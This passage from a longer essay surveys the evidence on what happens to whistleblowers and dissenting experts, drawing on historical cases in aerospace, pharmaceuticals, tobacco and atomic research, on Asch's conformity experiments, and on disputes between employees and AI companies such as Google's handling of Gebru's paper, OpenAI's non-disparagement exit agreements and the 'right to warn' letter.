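The measured rate of retaliation also depends on what counts as retaliation. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which pays insiders for exposing fraud against the government. Of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, about 80% described some kind of retaliation, but only 37% said the company had fired them. Plaintiffs have a reason to describe their employers harshly, so both figures may be too high.

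Dey and her co-authors also followed 89 of these whistleblowers through their profiles on a professional networking site. The whistleblowers spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry. These results are more encouraging than most accounts of whistleblowing, though people who never found decent work may be less likely to keep a profile online.

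Dey and colleagues compared the incomes of 86 whistleblowers with those of people of similar age and rank at the same firms. They had no pay records, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. By this measure the whistleblowers earned 7.3 to 8.6% less, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. Some losses could be much larger than the measured gap, because a whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss.

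Awards can make up for lost pay, at least on average. About 18.5% of the suits ended in a settlement, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and whistleblowers received about 20% of the money:

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

That average would cover more than twenty years of the estimated loss, but more than four in five suits produced no settlement, so most whistleblowers bore the loss without an award. The study also found that after appeals courts made the rewards more generous, the number of suits rose by 6.9% and the share that settled rose as well, which is some evidence that bigger awards don't attract mainly bad claims.

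Most drug company employees who won large awards for reporting fraud did not stay in the industry. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified in 17 successful federal cases. Each received a share of the settlement, and the median share was $3 million after legal fees and taxes. Of the 22 who had worked for the accused companies, 18 described pressure from their employers and only two still worked in the industry afterwards. None of the four outsiders changed jobs.

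The cases took almost five years on average, and the money came at the end. At least eight insiders described devastating financial losses in the meantime. One sold two houses, lost a retirement account and had several cars repossessed. This person, a new recruit, had been about to become a company's national trainer when security staff escorted them out of a vice president's office. Most of the 26 insiders thought the award was small given the time the case took and the damage to their careers, and people whose cases failed probably fared worse.

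For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed 92 people who had left their roles because of what they disclosed. Those who had been unemployed were out of work for three and a half years on average, about three times as long as the gap Dey's team found. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, 55 said it had happened to them. Forty of the 60 who gave income figures earned less than before, though 11 earned more.

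Their expenses rose as their incomes fell. Among the 40 who estimated their legal costs, 23 had spent more than £10,000 and two had spent more than £1 million. Those who retrained for another job paid about £16,000 on average. Kenny's team found many of these people through advocacy groups and excluded anyone who had spoken up and kept the same role, so the survey doesn't measure how often disclosure is this expensive.

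Colleagues who never reported anything may also lose wages. When the law gives whistleblowers more protection, companies with a history of misconduct may lower wages, largely through secrecy agreements, according to *Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025).

### Health and family

Much retaliation does not show up in pay records. Among the federal employees who perceived a reprisal, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, and half had received a poor performance appraisal. Only 9% said their agency had fired them, but the survey would have missed most people who had lost their jobs for good.

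Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018, *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*) gave standard questionnaires to 27 people in the Netherlands who had eventually reported misconduct outside their organisations. Twelve of them (44%) had severe mental health problems, compared with 7% of people matched by age, sex, education and household. Those who had spoken up at least four years earlier were in no better mental health than the rest, which suggests that the problems last, though with only 27 people the study could have detected only a very large difference. The researchers also recruited through bodies that advise whistleblowers and had no measurements from before the disclosures.

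The effects on family life are harder to assess. About 43% of the Dutch whistleblowers with partners reported a very negative effect on the relationship, and 53% of Rothschild's sample said that their family relations had suffered. Six of the drug industry insiders described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Yet Dey and colleagues searched public records and found no more divorces among whistleblowers than among their matched colleagues. These findings are compatible, because a marriage can become miserable without ending in divorce. Dey and colleagues also could not detect depression or anxiety from these records.

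### How the dissenters in the historical cases fared

Several of the scientists and engineers in the earlier cases recovered professionally, but usually elsewhere. This table excludes people at AI companies because too little time has passed since most of them dissented.

| Dissenter | Channel | Effect on career | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, Manhattan Project | Petition through official channels | FBI surveillance; Army kept the petition secret | Yes, as a professor in a new field, biology |
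| J. Robert Oppenheimer, government adviser | Official advisory committee | Lost his security clearance | No; the government vacated the decision after his death |
| Roger Cohen, Exxon | Internal memo on climate risk | No known penalty | Not needed; retired as a manager |
| Victor DeNoble, Philip Morris | Unapproved papers and talks, then Congress | Lost his laboratory and job; a secrecy agreement bound him for years | Partly; free to testify from 1994 |
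| Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson | Internal memo, then investigators, a court and television | Lost his job; faced a lawsuit and a smear campaign | Partly, as a teacher on about a tenth of his old pay |
| David Franklin, Parke-Davis | False Claims Act suit | Left after four months | Financially, through a $24.64 million award |
| Roger Boisjoly, Morton Thiokol | Memos, then testimony | Isolation at work, then sick leave | Yes, as a forensic engineer and ethics lecturer |
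| Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol | Refusal to sign, then testimony | Demotion | Yes, in charge of redesigning the joint |
| John Barnett, Boeing | Internal reports, then a legal complaint | Retired, alleging harassment | No; died before his case ended |

McDonald and Boisjoly are the most useful comparison because they worked for the same company, testified about the same launch and had the support of the same commission and members of Congress. Only McDonald's career at Thiokol recovered. An official inquiry and a powerful supporter could force an employer to restore someone's position, but they couldn't make Boisjoly's colleagues welcome him back.

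Other evidence also suggests that colleagues matter. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* linked retaliation to a lack of support from others, among both men and women. According to CFO, the study surveyed 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit. Retaliation could also cause the lack of support, since co-workers may avoid someone whom managers are already punishing.

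Being proved right helped dissenters less if they had no patron. The FAA confirmed in 2017 that Barnett's factory had lost track of faulty parts, but he was still fighting his retaliation case seven years later. A patron could help even before any inquiry had settled the facts. Stanford defended Gurkirpal Singh against Merck at that stage, though Singh also had the great advantage of not working for Merck.

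Wigand and Boisjoly both turned to teaching or lecturing, where they could use their expertise without needing the goodwill of their old industries. Szilard had an international reputation before he wrote his petition, while the junior scientists who signed it had much less to fall back on. All these people are famous partly because they turned out to be right. No commission would have restored the job of an engineer who lost it over a mistaken warning, and that engineer would probably not be in the table. Most people like Cohen, who disagreed in a memo and carried on with their careers, would probably be missing too.

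### What silence cost

An employee who says nothing also takes a risk. Five of the 26 drug industry whistleblowers said they had acted partly because they feared taking the blame when the fraud came out. Dyck and colleagues thought a wish to avoid legal liability mattered in about a third of their cases.

Others felt guilty. Brian Russell of Thiokol still regrets staying silent at the end of the call before the Challenger launch. Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, had argued against the launch, but he told the American broadcaster NPR in 2016 that he had felt guilty for thirty years and should have done more.

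Regret of this kind is one of the things to weigh when deciding whether to speak, and it may explain why some people speak up even when it is against their own interests. Federal employees told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that saving lives mattered more to them than punishment or reward, and that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more than unpleasant consequences for themselves. People may express more courage in a survey than they would show at work. But 22 of the 26 whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, most of whom had lost their careers in the industry, still thought what they had done was important.

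## Which conditions made dissent possible and effective

How much dissenters suffered does not predict how much they achieved. Roger Boisjoly lost his career at Morton Thiokol without stopping the Challenger launch. The scientists who campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy helped win it, and many of them went back to university jobs. Whether experts can state their disagreement is easily confused with whether the decision changes.

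Comparisons of similar disputes across the six industries suggest that seven conditions matter. Under the rule that an employee speaks if *p* × *B* exceeds *C*, legal protection, freedom to publish and an independent income lower *C*, the burden of speaking. Evidence that outsiders can check raises *p*, the chance that speaking works, as does an outside recipient with the power to stop or delay a project. A formal dissent procedure and colleagues who also object can both lower *C* and raise *p*. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the people and the evidence also differed.

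### What made it easier to speak

David Graham, an FDA safety official, told the Senate that his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. Some scientists at Merck, which sold the drug, had similar doubts, but the public learned of them only because patients sued. Legal protection may explain part of this difference, since Graham, as a federal employee, could invoke a law against retaliation. It can't explain all of it, because Graham's employer did not sell the drug. He testified after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, so his testimony added to the public record but did not affect that decision.

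Freedom from gags and from employer control of publication made a clearer difference. Exxon let its researchers publish their climate models in 1983 and 1984, so other scientists could use the results at once. Philip Morris made Victor DeNoble withdraw his paper on rats and nicotine, which kept the findings from most other researchers for years.

Income from outside the company helped Gurkipal Singh, whose university defended him when Merck complained about his lectures. Jeffrey Wigand still depended on Brown & Williamson for his family's health insurance after it fired him, and he signed a stricter secrecy agreement to restore it. But a university salary did not free Betty Dong from her contract with the sponsor of her research on thyroid drugs, and she withdrew her paper when the sponsor threatened to sue.

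NASA's two shuttle disputes over foam show what a formal dissent procedure can add. In 2003 Rodney Rocha did not want to jump the chain of command and left his strongest email about Columbia unsent. In 2006 Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, voted "no go" on Discovery partly to make sure that the decision went up to the administrator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. He and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, signed the flight certificate but crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote in their reasons. The procedure did not stop the launch, but it ensured that the administrator made the decision and knew their objections when he did.

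### What made the decision more likely to change

Two disputes at Boeing show that it helps when dissenters can take their concerns to an outside body with power. The two delegated engineers who insisted on new safety analysis for the 777 and 787 had the FAA's support, according to their union, and Boeing eventually did the work. Ed Pierson took his warnings about the 737 factory as far as Boeing's board, but production continued. Even with the FAA's support, however, the two engineers ended up in a dispute over retaliation.

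Research on ordinary workplaces supports the same conclusion. In a field study, Burris and colleagues (2022) found that the link between speaking up and an employee's own performance depended on whether the employee told a boss or a peer, and on how competent the listener was. They argue that employees benefit when they tell someone able to act. Because the study covered everyday problems at work, it supports a claim about rockets and aircraft only indirectly.

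Dissent is more effective when outsiders can check the evidence, because people with the power to act may not know whom to believe. Merck had to give the FDA the results of its VIGOR trial, so Steven Nissen and his colleagues could publish their own worrying analysis without an insider's help. Boeing did not have to share the worrying results of its 2012 simulator test of MCAS, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX without knowing about them.

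### Being heard and being heeded

The table shows how far each of the seven conditions was met in each industry's main dispute before the decision was made. Several entries are rough because companies' internal rules seldom become public.

| | Manhattan Project: petition, 1945 | Exxon: public message, 1988–2003 | Philip Morris: nicotine research, 1983–86 | Merck: Vioxx, 2000–04 | Thiokol: Challenger, 1986 | Boeing: 737 MAX design, 2012–18 |
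|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient with power | No | No | No | Yes, the FDA | Partly: NASA, the customer | Yes, the FAA |
| Formal dissent procedure | No | None known | None known | None known | No | Partly |
| Legal protection | No | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Freedom from gags and publication control | No | Yes, for science | No | Outside critics only | Unclear | Unclear |
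| Independent income | No | Consultants only | No | Outside critics only | No | No |
| Colleagues who dissented | Yes | No | One | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Evidence outsiders could check | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Could experts state their case?** | To officials, not to Truman | In journals | Inside the company | Yes, mostly outside critics | Yes, to NASA | Inside the company |
| **Did the decision change?** | No | No | No | Slowly | No | Not before the crashes |

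In five of the six disputes, experts stated their case, but the decision stayed the same. Szilard's petition had seventy signatures but never reached the President. Exxon's scientists published dozens of papers while the company's advertisements contradicted them. Vioxx, the partial exception, was the only dispute in which a regulator had both the power to act and the relevant data. Even there, the label was slow to change, and Merck withdrew the drug because of its own later trial.

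The atomic scientists' two campaigns make the best comparison because many of the same people took part in both. They lost the first, when their petition had to go through the Army, and largely won the second, when they could lobby a Congress that was still undecided. By then they also had more time and public support, so access to Congress was probably only part of the reason they succeeded.

These cases may exaggerate the need for an outsider, because disputes that managers settle sensibly seldom reach an inquiry. Exxon's managers, for example, responded to James Black's warning by paying for research. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that an outsider matters once the people in charge have heard and rejected the objection.

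### What one ally did in Asch's experiments

The best experimental evidence on dissenting colleagues comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated a student among six to eight others, who were secretly working for him, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, everyone else gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students tested gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group.

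Asch then gave the student a partner who answered truthfully, and errors fell to a quarter of their earlier rate, or about 9%. Errors also fell to 9% when the partner chose a line even further from the right length than the group's choice. A partner who broke the group's unanimity helped the student even without agreeing with him.

When the partner gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. On the Challenger call, Robert Lund first recommended a delay on the engineers' behalf and then reversed himself, and none of the engineers objected when NASA asked. Lund was also their superior, so the comparison is loose, but the experiment suggests that a colleague who changes sides discourages the others more than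 one who resigns.

Later researchers have repeated the basic result many times. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an error rate of 33% among 202 students in Switzerland, which dropped to 25% when the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. It also cites a review of 44 close replications that found an average error rate of 25%. The Swiss students then answered yes-or-no political questions after hearing the group's opinion. 72% of them agreed that trade unions should have more power when the group was in favor, compared with 29% when the group was against it. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points, which suggests that groups influence strategic dissent as well as factual dissent. The questions were mild, though, and the students may never have thought much about them.

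Critics say the usual account of Asch's experiment exaggerates how readily people conform. The students gave the right answer most of the time, and 95% of them defied the group at least once. The Psychologist found that none of the 20 textbooks in one assessment mentioned this figure. According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, people disagreed with the majority 95% of the time when it was large but not unanimous.

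Judging the length of a line is also unlike judging whether a rocket joint is safe. Asch's students could see the right answer, but an engineer who doubts her own reading of ambiguous data may be sensible to trust colleagues who know more. She also risks her job, rather than a few minutes' embarrassment among strangers. Both differences could make conformity stronger at work. In one small experiment on identifying suspects, which Franzen and Mader describe, a cash reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that Bosnian students conformed more to a majority from their own group. But friends at work may tolerate disagreement better than strangers do, a possibility that Franzen and Mader left open. The experiments give good reason to think an ally helps, but they can't show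 how much one would help an employee facing her manager.

### Unwritten rules about speaking up

The students in Asch's experiments did not have jobs at stake. To learn why employees keep quiet, the management researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed more than 230 people at every level of a large multinational technology company about times when they had or hadn't spoken up to someone senior. Edmondson recalled in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that people withheld good ideas as well as bad news, even though suggesting how to improve a process would seem to threaten nobody.

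Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced this silence to beliefs that employees take for granted. They identified five, which Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* summarises with sample statements:

- Whoever helped to create a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
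- Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of the group without warning.
- Speaking up harms your career.

Surveys linked these beliefs to silence even after the researchers allowed for other explanations. The researchers also found that people who are reluctant to speak up don't always feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes them as writing that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". This describes Rocha quite well and partly fits Brian Russell's silence on the Challenger call, though Russell also remembered feeling intimidated.

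Legal protection addresses only the belief that dissent harms careers, and only partly. A law can forbid a manager to dismiss an engineer for dissenting, but it can't make the engineer feel that it is polite to contradict the manager in front of a customer. A formal procedure for dissent may help more, because it makes something that would seem rude a normal part of the job.

Employees have some basis for believing in these rules. *Have Something To Say?* (2021), Maryland Smith's summary of research by Subra Tangirala and colleagues, reports that managers prefer to hear concerns in private because they want to save face in public. An employee who raises a doubt privately may get a better hearing, but colleagues who share it won't learn that they have an ally. If six engineers each take the same doubt to their manager separately, each may leave believing that the other five agree with the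 manager.

This research mostly concerns ordinary workplace problems and relies on people's own accounts of their silence. Someone who would never criticise the expenses system might still speak up about a faulty brake.

### Protected people who kept quiet, and unprotected people who spoke

Boeing's delegated employees had two of the listed conditions, a regulator to tell and formal protection from interference, yet those who knew about the bad simulator test apparently never told the FAA. The company still controlled their pay, and no rule required them to report the result. Two or three favourable conditions may do little if an important one is missing, or if staying silent breaks no rule.

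NASA's Starliner mission is a harder counterexample. By 2024 the agency had a formal dissent procedure, independent technical authorities and staff with federal legal protection. Yet some interviewees in its investigation said that managers ignored dissent and people berated safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA still brought the capsule home without its crew. The procedure and the number of objectors may have helped produce this cautious decision, even though many people hated how it was made.

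Others spoke with almost no protection. Szilard organised his petition while the FBI was following him. Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's launch recommendation, and Wigand gave evidence in Mississippi despite a Kentucky court order. Some people will speak even when *C* is very large. A few of Asch's students gave a possible reason. They had come to believe that the group was right, but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. An organisation that relies on such people will hear from very few of its staff, and may ignore those it does hear from. McDonald's refusal did not delay the launch, because Kilminster signed instead.

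### The price of listening to people who may be wrong

Making dissent easier will also bring in more mistaken objections. In January 2026 the former astronaut Charles Camarda went to NASA headquarters, hoping to discuss the Orion capsule's heat shield, which had returned damaged from an uncrewed flight around the Moon. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he complained that the administrator, Jared Isaacman, began by saying that the decision to fly a crew was final. The crew flew around the Moon and returned safely, and NASA reported in October that the heat shield had performed as expected. If critics like Camarda could have stopped the mission, they would have delayed a successful flight.

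The result shows that giving every worried expert a veto would stop some projects that would have succeeded, but it doesn't settle whether the risk was worth taking. Before the flight, another critic told Scientific American that he put the chance of failure below 50%, but he still objected to flying.

Recording and reviewing an objection costs far less than acting on it. Suppose 100 lift engineers each doubt the safety of a different brake, and 20 are right. If each objection costs $2,000 to record and review, and each brake costs $1 million to redesign, reviewing all the objections would cost $200,000. Redesigning all the brakes would cost $100 million, of which $80 million would go on brakes that were already safe. But records prevent accidents only if someone with power reads them and can identify many of the 20 valid objections. A dissent procedure therefore needs a capable recipient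 and evidence that the recipient can check.

Others besides O'Connor and Scolese objected to the 2006 launch. A propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres had rated the risk "unacceptable", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). But of the roughly 25 senior managers polled at the meeting, only O'Connor and Scolese voted no, the Sun Journal reported. The administrator could hear the objections, weigh them against the majority's view and go ahead. Objectors could put their disagreement on record without having to win the technical argument before the launch date.

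An employer could also demand so much evidence that it discourages the people it most needs to hear from. A procedure that accepts only finished proofs would have excluded Rocha, who was still asking for photographs, and would confirm the belief that nobody should raise a problem without solid data. Punishing honest mistakes would also discourage warnings, since an engineer can't know beforehand whether hers is correct. If Asch's result carries over to the workplace, even mistaken objectors can be useful, because they make it easier for others to disagree.

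A written objection may hurt a company most years later, in court. Patients' lawyers used Merck scientists' e-mails against the company, and Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory after its own lawyers had read the files. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep doubts out of writing, even when a written record would help its managers make a better decision.

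## Google and OpenAI, 2020–2024: paper review, exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

AI companies have also tried to control what their experts publish while employed and say after leaving. Between 2020 and 2024, staff at Google and OpenAI fought their employers over these restrictions at least as much as over the technology.

### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru helped lead a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she, four Google colleagues and several outside researchers wrote a paper about large language models, systems built by processing huge collections of text. They asked whether such models could become too big and might worsen prejudice and inequality. Google, which used language models in its products, told her to withdraw the paper.

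Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended this in an email to staff. He complained that the group had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although internal review takes two weeks, according to AI News (2021). He also said that reviewers thought the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on ways of reducing the harms it described, Fortune (2020) reported. Employees who supported Gebru replied that Google had at first approved the paper through its internal process, according to Information Age. Dean's email partly supports their account, since he also objected that someone had approved the paper without waiting for the reviewers.

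Academic referees often ask authors to fill gaps in a paper's references. Gebru objected mainly that managers could block research "with zero conversation". According to Data Center Dynamics, she told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and would resign after a suitable interval if there was none. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing the company of claiming to support diversity without acting on it and urging colleagues to seek outside pressure.

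A senior manager, Megan Kacholia, replied that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation. Kacholia ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" (Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*). Dean told staff that Gebru had resigned, but Gebru said Google had fired her, and that she had only set conditions and promised to respond after her holiday.

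Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, as Google said, but she had offered to leave later, and only if talks failed. Google ended her job at once and cited her message to the mailing list as the reason. In Hirschman's terms, she threatened exit to strengthen her voice, and Google accepted the exit without the discussion she had asked for.

More than 1,200 Google employees signed an open letter calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship", NDTV reported, but Gebru did not get her job back. She and her outside co-authors published the paper in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Philip Morris had bound both DeNoble and Mele with secrecy agreements, but Google had no such control over academics at other institutions.

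### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory, and a non-profit board still controlled it in 2023. On 17 November that year the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the old board left.

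The signers dissented from the board's decision, but they sided with the executive who would run the company if they won. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to let employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team at OpenAI, did not sign the letter. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there had been pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should go, but disliked the letter partly because it did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

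Much of the support was probably still sincere. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded that most employees preferred to work at a conventional start-up, where their equity could be worth millions of dollars. According to a 2023 headline in a reading list by the essayist Gwern, employees celebrated Altman's return with a party. Staff also had little reason to trust the board, because it never explained in detail what Altman had done. The signatures therefore show that employees wanted him back, but they are weak evidence about whether he had been candid, because few signers were in a position to judge.

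Gebru could threaten Google only with her own departure, though AI News reported that other prominent AI researchers left after she did. At OpenAI, almost all the employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave, and they risked little because Microsoft had jobs for them. Employees who might later want to criticise OpenAI under Altman would have to do so individually, and OpenAI had already attached a financial cost to doing that.

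### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, often more than half of their expected compensation. Once equity has vested, employees normally regard it as theirs, like salary already in the bank. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company was using vested equity to stop former employees from criticising it. The documents she obtained show how this worked:

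1. A departing employee received a letter saying that anyone with vested equity had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep it.
2. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement that lasted for life. It also prohibited the signer from revealing that the agreement existed, as Willison (2024) quotes Piper's first report. In exchange, the employee received only the equity they had already earned.
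3. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. One man refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that if he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which people can turn shares in a private company into cash.

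OpenAI could threaten to exclude former employees from tender offers and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But people who couldn't sell their shares couldn't use them to pay expenses such as a mortgage. Jeffrey Wigand had faced a similar choice over his family's health insurance.

Most people signed, probably in part because the secrecy clause made it hard for a leaver to find out whether anyone else had refused. The threat may not have been lawful. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented former OpenAI employees without charge, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, so an employer cannot demand a new promise before handing them over. No court ruled on his argument, and an employee with a week to decide would have risked losing a fortune by relying on it.

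### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance. He told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against the risks of AI. He said Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and refused to sign the exit agreement.

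Kokotajlo expected to lose equity worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), or about $1.7 million, according to Gazetteer SF. He guessed that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. In return, he could criticise OpenAI using public facts, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from disclosing what he had learned inside.

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published more documents, including incorporation papers Altman had signed in April 2023 that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team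 had noticed it about a month earlier. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, since executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but they show that the terms had reached the people best placed to stop them. OpenAI's representatives were still pressing leavers to sign that spring.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also drop the clause from its exit paperwork and release past employees from it, except those whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

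OpenAI reversed a five-year-old policy within a week of the first report, much faster than most employers in earlier cases responded to dissent. It probably moved quickly because outsiders could easily judge the dispute by reading the contracts, and because it could give way without delaying a product.

The reversal left some matters unsettled. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but this was not a promise. In some of the release emails, the company said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreements. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got an email freeing him to criticise OpenAI, but he thought he might still be forbidden to mention that the ban had existed. He asked for permission to mention it and received it.

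The threat to equity was only one of the pressures to keep quiet, and removing the non-disparagement clause left the others in place. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed the agreement but could not recall money ever affecting what she said. She put more blame on confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI developers, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends. Many researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts.

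### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

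| Position at the time | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

All four of the current OpenAI employees withheld their names. That is too few people for a firm conclusion, but it fits the fear of retaliation that some of the signers described. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
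2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

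The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, an AI company might promise to spend a month testing each new model for dangerous abilities, then give its testers a week. If no law requires the test, breaking that promise is not illegal, and a tester who reports it to a regulator may have no protection. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, similarly worried that OpenAI's staff might not get enough time to apply the company's published safety framework properly. The federal rule that protects civil servants who report a specific danger does not cover company staff. Legislators have since begun to address the gap.

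Aschenbrenner's experience suggests why the signers wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company. By his account, he wrote a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against foreign spies, shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and received a formal warning from the personnel department for sharing it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and that the company told him it would have only given him a warning if not for the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

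### Objections to the letter

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who shared many of the signers' worries about AI, thought the fourth principle was a serious mistake. He argued that releasing an AI developer's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later go public. This would defeat the letter's purpose, because the excluded researchers would learn less about the risks they were meant to report.

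Amanda Askell, who worked at the rival developer Anthropic, answered that colleagues there asked for her ethical concerns before launches, even though this might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections made inside the company, which are easier to welcome than disclosures to a newspaper.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the signers asked for. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Achiam's objection is stronger where no such process exists, because employees would then be free to go straight to the public. Even with a process in place, somebody has to decide when it has "failed", and the letter does not settle this. The New Jersey judges had the same difficulty with Grace Pierce's appeal to her own medical judgement.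 A regulator that could receive secrets in confidence would ease the problem, because employees could report a danger without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

Critics also said the signers had given few details about what was wrong. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but later acknowledged that it had run a small test of an early version before a joint safety board reviewed it. The signers' confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail. Because of those agreements, outsiders also cannot tell whether a critic is holding back damaging evidence or has none.

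Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer. He signed because he thought any company building such powerful technology should protect employees who speak out. He was still at Google DeepMind in 2025. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and no longer depends on an AI developer for his income.

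Other safety researchers who lost faith in OpenAI went to a competitor. Jan Leike, who had led the team Aschenbrenner worked on, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Wigand could not have done this after leaving Brown & Williamson, because no tobacco company would have hired him. Competition for AI researchers makes it easier to leave a developer in protest, but those who join another still earn their living by building the technology they worry about.

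## AI developers in 2026: a joint statement, resignations and dismissals

Only one serving employee of an AI developer signed the "right to warn" letter by name in June 2024. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a statement about the risk of losing control of AI. It had become respectable to worry about AI in public, but it was less clear whether employees could safely disagree with their employers about it. Several researchers resigned before criticising their companies, and OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff that autumn for disputed reasons.

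### A statement that employers endorsed

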